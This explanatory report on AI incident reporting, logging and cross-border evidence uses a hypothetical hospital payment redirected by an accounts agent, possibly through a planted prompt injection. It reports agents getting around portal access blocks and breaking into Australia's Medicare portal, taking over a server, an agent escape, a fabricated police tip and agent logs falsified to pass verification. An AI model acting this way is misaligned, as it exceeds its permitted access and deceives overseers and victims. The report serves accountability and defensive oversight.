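Older rules don't depend on whether AI was involved, so they can apply to agents that the AI laws miss. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must report a personal data breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A vendor that processes data for the organisation must inform the organisation of a breach without undue delay. The organisation must document every breach, including those it doesn't have to report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

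NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers hospitals and many other organisations. It requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month later. Directives take effect through national law, and Ireland missed the October 2024 deadline for passing its own. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA requires notice of a breach within 60 days, but only if the breach involves health information.

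### Which duties the hospital payment triggers

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Status, December 2026 | Hospital payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider to national authority or AI Office | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | In force, but no system is yet high-risk | No |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code | Developer of a systemic-risk model to AI Office | Serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days under the code | In force | Almost certainly not |
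| SB 53 | Frontier developer to California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force | No |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developer to New York | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 | No |
| GDPR | Organisation in charge of the data to data protection authority | Personal data breach that poses a risk | 72 hours | In force | Depends on the data |
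| NIS2 | Hospital to national cyber authority | Significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | Depends on national law | Unlikely |
| Ireland's Criminal Justice Act 2011 | Anyone with useful information to the police | Listed offences, including many frauds | As soon as practicable | In force | Probably |

Article 73 would not cover the payment even in 2028. The hospital is a deployer, the accounts agent is almost certainly not high-risk, and €48,000 is probably not "serious harm to property" for a hospital, although the Act gives no figure. By contrast, if the hospital's triage software ranked a patient with chest pain too low and the patient died, the software's provider would have to report the death as soon as it suspected a link, and within ten days at most.

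Whether the hospital must report under the GDPR depends on whose data the agent changed or exposed. A limited company's bank details are not personal data, but those of a self-employed physiotherapist are, and a fraudster's change to them could be a breach. A planted instruction would be more worrying, because anyone who could make the agent redirect a payment might also have made it forward invoices with patients' names on them. To rule that out, the hospital needs the agent's trace. It may have only 72 hours to get it, so the export deadline in its contract has to be shorter. If the facts are still unclear, the hospital can report in stages.

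Under NIS2, the duty to report an incident depends on its severity. For cloud providers and similar digital firms, the Commission considers an incident significant if it causes a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Those thresholds don't apply to hospitals, but they suggest that a €48,000 loss would not count as significant.

Irish criminal law is the closest fit. Under section 19 of the 2011 Act, a person commits an offence by withholding, without reasonable excuse, information they believe could help the police prevent or prosecute a listed offence. Once the hospital believes a fraudster sent the email, it should call the police, as it would if a clerk had made the payment.

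No rule in the table would require the vendor to warn its other customers about this payment, so another hospital would hear of it only if its own contract required a warning.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, wants to fill part of this gap. On August 4, 2026, it published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential incident reports and turn them into advice for everyone. People from Nvidia, Cisco, Red Hat, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face helped write the draft, according to *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) from the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software and hosts the project.

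Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three main triggers. A member would report when an AI system:

- accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- continues probing a production target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

Members would also report certain near misses. The draft says that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that believing an environment was simulated does not remove the duty. Anthropic's incidents fit this description closely, because Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access.

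After a reportable event, members would preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* counts nine categories of evidence, including human approvals, and argues that such a list determines which incidents an institution can see. For the hospital, including approvals improves on Article 12 of the AI Act, which does not generally require them to be recorded.

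SAFE has several deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on the repairs | 90 days |

The 72-hour limit comes from Cybersecurity Dive, which also notes that security, legal and investigative constraints could delay the 30-day publication. If the periods had started on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, its confidential report would have been due on July 24, the public one on August 19 and the update on repairs on October 18. These periods are reasonable for analysis, but 72 hours is long for a warning. Anthropic's notices, which were sent only after a weekend, would roughly have met that limit. "As soon as possible" is the better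 standard for warning affected organisations, provided someone checks whether members meet it.

The near-miss category may matter more than the main triggers. By June 27, OpenAI's agents had taken over a package server inside OpenAI's own systems but had not yet reached anyone else's. That would not meet the first trigger, and it probably would not meet the harm tests in the EU or California. Only a scheme that collects near misses would clearly have called for a report at that point, two weeks before the intrusion.

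SAFE would do little to help the hospital, because a security scheme can easily miss cases where an authorised agent pays the wrong person. The accounts agent had permission to change bank details and make payments, and as far as anyone knows it leaked nothing.

### How far the aviation comparison holds

SAFE's supporters compare it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for pilots and others in US aviation. A pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules. NASA removes the pilot's identity from the report and returns a slip as proof of filing. The FAA then waives penalties for inadvertent violations reported within ten days, unless they involve a crime or an accident. According to TinyFish, ASRS has received over a million reports and has never compromised a reporter's identity.

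In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes using the system. Another transmission drowned out part of a controller's message, and Accascina mistook an instruction to "remain clear" of an airspace for permission to enter it. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could have killed someone on a busier day. Accascina reported it because NASA had no power to punish and no commercial interest in the outcome.

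SAFE lacks much of what made that report possible. Its draft proposes neutral governance that no single vendor controls, but the companies that drafted it sell AI and security products, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". SAFE also has no legal safe harbour, which would protect companies from penalties or lawsuits over what they disclose. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but that is weak evidence because Nvidia helped write the draft and the companies most likely to object had the least reason to join the discussion.

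The two schemes also differ in who reports. ASRS protects an individual pilot, while SAFE would receive reports from companies. OpenAI's on-call staff best understood the June 27 alert, but a scheme for companies would give them nowhere to report a decision they regret. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers can only make it harder for staff to report such decisions.

A reader of Accascina's article, Justin Flores, added that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray even if the pilot doesn't report it. Outsiders cannot observe AI companies this way. Flores cited ROME, an Alibaba agent whose escape first looked like an ordinary security incident. The team traced the activity to its own agent by matching firewall times against training records, then mentioned it only as an anecdote in a much longer paper. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common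 record where none exists. That is true, but the record would omit whatever companies chose not to report.

Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the harness, the software around an agent, to a flight recorder. This is the weakest part of the comparison with aviation. Investigators use flight recorders after accidents, and the ASRS waiver does not cover accidents. A flight recorder is also a separate device that the crew cannot rewrite, whereas Dai and colleagues made an agent's own software write false records that still passed verification. A gateway or ledger outside the harness would be a much closer equivalent.

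The comparison does hold for collecting small failures and publishing their lessons. ASRS keeps reports confidential but makes its database and safety bulletins public. Accascina wants SAFE to publish by default too, with narrow, time-limited exceptions, and thinks the company involved should be able to correct errors but not decide alone whether publication is safe. Without publication, developers outside the membership will repeat mistakes that members already understand.

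### Mandatory or voluntary

Voluntary reporting schemes depend on which companies join. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported on October 9 that the alliance listed more than 100 companies, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic made the models in July's best-documented incidents. When asked whether rivals would share information, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford conceded that market pressures would always lead some to question it. He also said that hundreds of companies were waiting for approval, so the list may grow. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presents SAFE as a request for comments, so its deadlines should not be treated as binding.

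A legal duty to report covers companies that would rather stay silent, but it has drawbacks. The law has to define reportable incidents precisely enough to enforce, which tends to exclude near misses. A company facing fines will let its lawyers write the report, and they will include as little as the law permits. A mandatory form also won't produce the sensitive evidence that Ezell and colleagues found missing from voluntary databases unless the law requires it. In medicine, near misses may be 7 to 100 times as common as harmful events, and an authority that received reports of all of them might not read any of them properly.

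The two approaches work better together. The FAA's waiver matters to pilots because the FAA could otherwise penalize them. A company with no duty to report faces no such penalty, so a safe harbour would offer it less. A sensible arrangement would require companies to promptly notify authorities and victims whenever an agent causes serious harm or enters someone else's system without permission. Companies would report near misses to a confidential body with no power to punish, and those that did so quickly and honestly would get limited protection.

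That protection should cover the report but not the underlying logs. If filing a report also made the trace of the hospital's payment secret, the vendor could file one and leave the supplier with no way to prove its case.

A bill in Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous activity to the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering it, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. For the gravest cases, the department would have to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours. Reportable activity includes attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even if they cause no injury or damage. This fits what OpenAI's agents were doing in June better than California's definition does, but the bill is aimed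 at developers and would not cover a hospital.

### Senator Markey's investigation board

An authority that receives an incident report may still have to rely on the company to explain why the incident happened. Critics argue that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they investigate their own agents. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations to investigate major incidents independently. It is more like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, than ASRS. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

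The board could subpoena evidence and testimony and would have to publish its findings and recommendations, but it could not make or enforce regulations. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that the board would also examine failures of government oversight and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. The bill combines compulsory investigation with confidential reporting, as aviation does, but it would give both jobs to one body, while aviation keeps them separate. A company might hesitate to report a near miss, even anonymously, to a board that could later subpoena it.

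A board with subpoena power would have helped in the Hugging Face case, where METR and Redwood Research depended on the access that OpenAI allowed. The board could have asked why on-call staff let the run continue on June 27, but it could not have recovered the action times missing from the transcripts, because a subpoena obtains only records that exist. Its effectiveness would therefore depend on logging and retention rules.

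The board also might not take such a case. SC Media describes its remit as hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov's broader description covers non-federal systems generally, "particularly those supporting critical infrastructure". Hugging Face is a private company that hosts AI models, and the Australian portal belongs to another government. Under the narrower description, the board might have had no authority over either of the incidents that supported the case for creating it.

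The bill is unlikely to pass for now. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that month, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. AI executives instead signed a safety accord with President Trump on September 29. Until the law changes, outside investigators will usually need an American AI company's invitation to investigate it.

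## When several vendors hold parts of the record

At least six organisations hold records of the hospital's €48,000 payment. In this example, the vendor supplies the approval screen and the hospital stores the clerks' decisions.

| Holder | Records it probably has | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The requests it received, the model's raw reasoning, safety flags | Whether the payment went through |
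| Agent vendor | Prompts, settings and the trace of each run | The model's raw reasoning |
| Cloud host (here the same company as the model provider) | Network connections, and sign-ins by the agent and the vendor's staff | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Maker of the accounts software | Old and new bank details, and the login that changed them | Why the details changed |
| Bank | The payment instruction as it arrived, and the receiving account | The email that led to it |
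| Hospital | The email, its attachment and the clerk's approval | The prompt version in use |

The supplier can add only that it never sent the email. The hospital needs the attachment from its own inbox to confirm that it contained a planted instruction, and the vendor's trace to see whether the model received it. The hospital also depends on the vendor to rule out a changed setting, and the vendor might be liable if the setting had changed.

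### What NIST found about monitoring

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed such problems for NIST in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They held three workshops in 2025 with federal agencies, companies and researchers, and reviewed 87 papers. They identified fragmented logging as one barrier. When services keep separate logs, someone has to collect and combine them before anyone can follow a single task. Workshop participants also complained of "information asymmetry in monitoring" and said they couldn't see what outside applications did with their data. They did not agree on who should do the monitoring.

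The report is good evidence that practitioners run into these obstacles. It is weak evidence about which matters most, because it relies on notes of what participants said and doesn't measure how often each problem occurs. Its literature review stops in June 2025, a year before the main agent incidents.

### How one missing identifier breaks the reconstruction

Companies can join their records if each stores an identifier that another also holds. The hospital's case needs at least four such links:

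| Link | Identifier that makes it |
|---|---|
| Email to agent run | Message number 8841, saved in the vendor's trace |
| Agent run to the model's reasoning | The model provider's request number, saved in the trace |
| Agent run to the new bank details | The run number, passed to the accounts software |
| Agent run to the payment | Bank reference 77-410, saved in the trace |

Suppose the vendor's software didn't save the provider's request numbers. The vendor sends requests for all its customers through one account, at about ten a second, and its clock may be up to two seconds ahead of or behind the provider's. The request behind the change of bank details could then be any of about 40 in the provider's log. The provider could search those requests for the supplier's name, but only if it still has their text. It can't simply hand over all 40, because most belong to other customers.

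The hospital could still show that the email led to the payment, because the other three links survive. But it would lose the model's reasoning before the change and any safety flag the provider raised. If the bank reference were missing instead, the hospital would have to match the payment by amount and time. That works for an unusual payment of €48,000 but works poorly for 30 identical monthly fees.

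Rao and colleagues describe agent identifiers as neither standardised nor mature. They also cite the privacy risk that an outsider could identify a user from the times and details of the agent's activity, even if the identifier itself reveals nothing about the user.

### Clocks and formats

Differences between clocks can change the meaning of a record. In the hospital's log, the software held the change at 10:13:40 and the clerk approved it at 10:13:42. Suppose the first time came from the vendor's clock and the second from the hospital's. If the hospital's clock was three seconds ahead of the vendor's, the clerk approved the change one second before the software held it. If the hospital's clock was three seconds behind, the clerk approved the change five seconds after the software held it.

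Date and time formats cause more ordinary trouble. A US vendor may write July 8 as 07/08, which an Irish reader would take for August 7. Investigators can resolve such differences if each company documents its format and time zone. But a bank statement may give only the date of a payment, and documenting the format won't supply the missing time.

### Short and zero retention

Records of one agent run can expire at different times, even at a single provider. OpenAI's developer documentation lists retention rules for each feature. By default, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It keeps data stored through its agents interface until the customer deletes it. Agents can also run code in a hosted container, and OpenAI deletes the files there when the container expires. Anything the agent sends to an outside tool server falls under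 that server's policy.

Customers can also apply for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the abuse logs and overrides any request to store a response, though some features can still store data. Customers who want European storage may also have their content excluded from these logs, because OpenAI offers that storage only with one of four special arrangements, two of which generally exclude customer content. A hospital that asks its vendor to store data in Europe might therefore lose the provider's copy of the evidence without realising it.

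A provider may keep its safety flags much longer than the text that triggered them. Anthropic keeps flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and their classification scores for up to seven. For the last five of those years, an investigator could learn that a classifier had flagged a conversation but could not check why. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under a zero-retention agreement.

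Providers have also begun to limit zero retention. Anthropic makes some models available through Amazon's and Google's clouds only if the customer turns on retention, and OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular customers and models. These rules help providers detect misuse, but they don't give the hospital a right to a copy. One of OpenAI's arrangements stores the content in encrypted logs that no person may review unless the law requires it.

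Thirty days is short compared with how long recent incidents took to surface. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, adds two examples to OpenAI's 84-day delay in notifying Australia. An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. In each case, an affected organisation that kept logs for only 30 days would have had none left from the incident to check.

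Deployers lose records too. Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue responds to incidents in which staff have used AI tools without approval. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Wityak says firewall records of connections to AI platforms are likely to disappear first. Some clients spend three days looking for logs, then report that they can't find them or never stored them. The hospital should find out now how long its own firewall keeps records, since it can do this without relying on a vendor.

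### Reasoning that customers cannot read

No setting gives customers Claude's raw chain of thought, according to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but newer Claude models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes a similar policy for the older o3 and o4-mini models, which show users only a summary of their reasoning. OpenAI cites safety as its reason, and Anthropic cites preventing misuse.

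If the hospital's vendor used Claude and never asked for summaries, the reasoning field in its trace would be empty. But Claude returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the vendor sends back so that the model can continue a task. The vendor can store this copy but not read it. In principle, a vendor that saved these copies could still have the reasoning after Anthropic deleted its own logs, though it would need Anthropic to decrypt them.

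The hospital's contract could require the vendor to save the encrypted copies, but it wouldn't oblige Anthropic to open them. Copies from several current models, including Fable 5.2, work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one, so the vendor should keep that account open until any dispute ends.

Some Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, and a vendor can choose to receive these as readable text. Investigators could use an update such as "New bank details found in the attachment, updating supplier 2210" to work out where to look. The update would still be the agent's own account of its work. The model can also skip an update, so a missing one proves little.

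### Purchase routes, prices and secrecy

Before asking for records, the hospital has to find out which company has them. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes customer data for Claude Platform on AWS, while Amazon processes it for Claude through Amazon Bedrock, although both products run on Amazon's cloud. Google Cloud also sells two versions, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. A hospital that knew only that its vendor used "Claude on Amazon" could send its request to the wrong company and lose a week of a 30-day retention period.

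A reseller can make this harder if it has the contract with the provider but no access to the logs. The hospital's request would then go from the vendor to the reseller to the provider, and each might wait for the next to reply. Access can also depend on the customer's relationship with the seller. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, customers who want the full reasoning of the older Claude 4 models have to contact their account team. A large customer might get an answer that a small one doesn't.

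Detailed logs may cost extra. One participant in NIST's workshops described monitoring as an "extra feature" that customers have no incentive to pay for unless vendors persuade them. The hospital should therefore run its pre-purchase test on the plan it intends to buy.

Some vendors have the records but don't want to share them, and Rao and colleagues cite trade secrets, legal exposure and privacy commitments to other business customers as reasons. These concerns are legitimate, but they apply to different material. A prompt may be a trade secret, but the time of a tool call or the account number in its arguments almost certainly isn't. A vendor that withholds the whole trace to protect its prompt is therefore withholding more than it needs to.

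### Running an open-weight model instead

The hospital could avoid some of these problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, anyone who runs the company's open-weight gpt-oss models can see the raw reasoning. OpenAI advises against showing it to end users because it may contain harmful content or reveal confidential instructions.

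| Evidence | Hosted model | Open-weight model that the deployer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | With the provider, often for a short time | With the deployer, if it saves it |
| Safety flags | With the provider | None, unless the deployer runs its own monitor |
| Second copy of each request | With the provider, until deletion | None |
| Ability to rerun the same version | Until the provider withdraws it | As long as the deployer keeps the model and its settings |

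With an open-weight model, the deployer controls how long it keeps the records, but there is no provider log to fall back on if those records are lost or disputed. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against a model provider's stored copies. A hospital that ran everything itself would have no outside record of the model's work, so its supplier would have to trust the hospital's account. The bank's record would still be independent, but it would cover only the payment.

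If the vendor ran the open-weight model, it would hold the prompts, the traces and the reasoning. The hospital would have fewer companies to ask, but the company holding all this evidence might owe the hospital money. Rao and colleagues also report that open-weight models are harder to monitor after release, because no central organisation necessarily sees how people use them. For a small hospital, better access to a model's reasoning probably doesn't justify the work of running the model.

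### NIST's workshop on AI incidents

NIST returned to vendor control at a May 14, 2026 workshop with more than 400 attendees and published its report in November. According to ExecutiveGov, participants found that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may control both the technical records and the means of fixing a problem. Government and business procurement channels can also limit access to information during an incident. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notices and commitments to provide evidence. They also noted that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions.

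NIST plans to update several of its guides. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that a revision of its incident-response guide, SP 800-61, may have one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Work on monitoring could lead NIST to revise its log-management guide, SP 800-92, to cover telemetry, the origin of data and forensic evidence. NIST may also develop common practices for tracing what AI systems do.

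The proposed split could be awkward for the hospital. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the workshop's opening slides, classed prompt injection as an attack on an AI system and operational failures as malfunctions. The payment would count as an attack if the attachment contained a planted instruction, but probably as a malfunction if the agent mistook a forged email for a real one. The hospital might need the vendor's trace to find out which guidance to follow, so both parts should begin with the same steps for preserving evidence.

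MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines and that participants saw a conflict between preserving prompts and protecting the sensitive information in them. A buyer about to sign a contract can't wait for NIST to resolve that conflict.

### Shared identifiers and formats

The easiest remedy is for each company to store the run's identifier with its own entry and pass it along. The IETF drafts propose ways to do this, but the hospital and its vendor could start without a standard. The vendor could save the model provider's request number in its trace and put the run's identifier in the payment's reference field, which would carry it into the bank's records.

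An identifier shows only that two records are labeled as belonging together. It can't restore a log that one company has deleted, and an action outside the agent's normal software may not carry an identifier at all. NIST slides describe ISO/IEC 25870 as covering data elements for reporting AI incidents. A common format like this would help the hospital and the vendor describe an incident in the same terms, but it wouldn't connect their logs.

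### Evidence escrow

In evidence escrow, a neutral company holds a copy of the records and releases it only under agreed conditions. The hospital's vendor could deposit each new prompt and settings file on the day it goes live. The escrow company would release them to an independent expert after written notice of an incident, so the vendor wouldn't have to show its prompts to the hospital's staff.

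Some existing products resemble parts of this arrangement. OpenAI offers a form of zero retention with automated safety checks that requires storage under the customer's control. OpenAI's encrypted logs also limit who can read the content. Neither is true escrow, because OpenAI or its customer still controls the copy, and either could be a party to the dispute.

Escrow captures only what someone deposits. The vendor could deposit prompt version 31 and run version 32. An expert could expose the difference by comparing the deposit with a request in the model provider's log, but only until the provider deleted that request. The vendor also can't deposit a readable copy of the model's reasoning if it never received one.

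### A neutral investigator

A neutral investigator could read every company's records without passing one company's secrets to another. The idea is older than Senator Markey's bill. The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* describes a 2021 Harvard workshop on a cyber investigation body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board.

A public board would be unlikely to take a €48,000 case. The hospital and its vendor could instead name an independent expert in their contract and agree to split the fee. The expert would have no power over the bank or the model provider, which did not sign the contract. A log kept for 30 days could also expire before the expert starts work, so on the first day the hospital should ask every holder to preserve its records, before anyone agrees on who will read them.

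### Logging at the hospital's own gateway

The most useful step the hospital can take on its own is to send the agent's traffic through a gateway the hospital controls. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, guidance published in October by NIST and two other US agencies recommends limiting traffic to a strict list of permitted network destinations and routing it through a monitored gateway. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, but the same design suits an accounts department.

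The gateway would sit between the vendor's cloud and the hospital's inbox, accounts software and bank connection. It should hold the passwords for those systems so that the agent can't reach them any other way. It could record the email the agent read, the old and new account numbers and the payment instruction, all with timestamps from the same clock. The hospital would still have these records if the vendor went out of business.

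The TechRadar piece criticises the October guidance for leaving identity systems out of its list of things to monitor. The criticism is fair because logs of sign-ins, access grants and tokens come from systems the agent doesn't write to. The hospital should keep these logs alongside the gateway's records. They would show, for example, whether someone had given the agent a second login that bypassed the gateway.

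A gateway can't record what happens between the vendor and the model provider. It would miss the prompt, the model version, the reasoning, the safety flags and any tool call that the vendor's software refused before it reached the hospital. It also adds a point of failure, since payments would stop whenever it broke down. The hospital should regularly send a fingerprint of the gateway's log to an outside party, because the hospital may be in dispute with the vendor or the supplier.

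Even with these limits, the gateway is the best place for the hospital to start, because the vendor has to do little more than change how the agent connects. The gateway's logs would probably show what the agent read, changed and paid, but not whether the vendor had altered the prompt the week before. Prompts and settings are therefore the records most worth putting in escrow.

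## When evidence must cross national borders

The hospital can ask its vendor to put prompts in escrow because it is a customer. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Much of the evidence belonged to a company in another country. Services Australia was not a customer of that company, so it had no contract under which to ask for the evidence.

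### The Medicare statistics portal

The agent ran on an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent got around the blocks. It opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

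The best chronology comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on November 23. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses Australian Eastern Standard Time, which puts the intrusion on June 19 rather than June 18, the date in most other accounts.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, 4–5am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
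| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42am | OpenAI emails a mailbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11, 2:12pm | Services Australia finds the email in a daily sweep and starts triage | 84 |
| September 14 | Staff begin checking whether the flaw is real | 87 |
| September 15 | They confirm it and tell the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
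| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator hear of it | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the intrusion | 97 |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) mentions the September 15 report to the cyber centre. The 84-day figure for OpenAI's delay is counted from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email.

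OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days that passed before the prime minister's office learned of the incident. For up to 54 of those days, it apparently did not know what its agent had done, and it found out only by reviewing billions of old runs. At least 29 more days passed after its security team had documented the incident. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this later delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That is a poor reason to delay a warning, because the flaw was open to anyone else who found it and a two-line message would have been enough to get the portal taken offline. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded to a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that "it is better to inform, even with partial information," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches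 but avoids full public glare* (2026).

The government's nine-day delay was a separate failure. The email went unread for a day and a half, then a weekend passed before anyone began to validate it. OpenAI had described both a "security vulnerability" and an intrusion that had already happened, but staff handled the message as a possible flaw to verify. An earlier audit had called Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. The more serious problem is that the agency had not noticed the intrusion in the 83 days before the email. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why, the Cyprus Mail reported.

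### What Australian investigators could obtain

Investigators had the portal's records and OpenAI's email, which explained how the agent, without an account or password, had made the server carry out instructions. OpenAI offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", and later said it was providing technical information. The Australian Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

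None of these offers committed OpenAI to hand over the agent's full trace. The portal's records could show which requests reached the server, but not the agent's instructions, what it tried elsewhere or what it did with the files afterwards. Australia depended on OpenAI's cooperation for that information.

The public accounts disagree on points that a trace might settle. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, but a later iTnews article is headlined *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal*. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's contact with three other websites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But according to the December chronology, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three,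 the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a partly machine-written digest of other reports, says the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This makes evidence held abroad harder to obtain, because most legal tools for compelling it require a criminal case.

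California, whose attorney general can subpoena companies, sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint also cites the Australian sites, according to Inc. Russia. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but made only 27 public. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety. If the figures are right, OpenAI's home state learned more than the public did, and perhaps more than a foreign government whose system the agent had entered.

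### The review's outcome

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the government's response. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* included how AI firms should notify the government and cooperate during an incident. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not release the findings, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders cannot check what the investigators learned or which records they used.

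The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time (recommendation 3). It also suggests exploring protections for people who disclose incidents and near misses (recommendation 4) and an offence of failing to prevent harm by a model (recommendation 8). EconoTimes notes that the review creates no reporting duty and sets no start date for one. The government also plans a regulator that can impose large fines (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*) and expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

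Bot Mutiny lists six obligations that the government is considering for AI companies. They include rapid notice and independent evaluation of models, but do not require companies to preserve an agent's trace or give it to investigators. If the law follows that list, the next Australian agency to receive such an email will be notified sooner, but may still have to rely on the company to provide the evidence voluntarily.

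### Personal data in the logs

The Medicare intrusion apparently exposed no personal information. The hospital would have a harder time, because its agent reads an inbox full of names.

Under the GDPR, the hospital needs a purpose for keeping personal data in a log, may keep no more than that purpose requires, and must delete it when the purpose ends. These rules allow an audit trail. The hospital could justify keeping the trace of a payment for two years in case a supplier sues, but it would struggle to justify keeping every email the agent only read for that long.

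Sending the log out of Europe requires a further legal basis. If the US vendor has certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, the hospital can rely on the European Commission's decision that certified companies protect data adequately. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025, and an appeal followed. If the vendor has not certified, the hospital can use the Commission's standard contract clauses, after assessing whether US law would undermine them. An exception also covers transfers necessary for legal claims, but European regulators read it narrowly. They expect the sender to use anonymous data if that is enough, coded data if it is not, and names only if neither is enough.

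Even with a valid basis for transferring log data to the vendor, the hospital still has to limit each transfer to what the investigation needs.

### Court orders and foreign records

In 2013 US authorities obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. A US warrant can therefore reach an Irish hospital's agent logs in a US company's Dublin data centre. The hospital can't use the Act to obtain evidence for a €48,000 dispute, because only governments can use the Act's powers.

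The Act also allows agreements that let one country's police send orders directly to providers in the other. Australia's agreement took effect in January 2024, but it would have been little use in the Medicare case because it covers serious crime and the police had opened no investigation. Australian orders also may not target US persons, including companies incorporated in the United States, so police could not have used one to investigate OpenAI itself.

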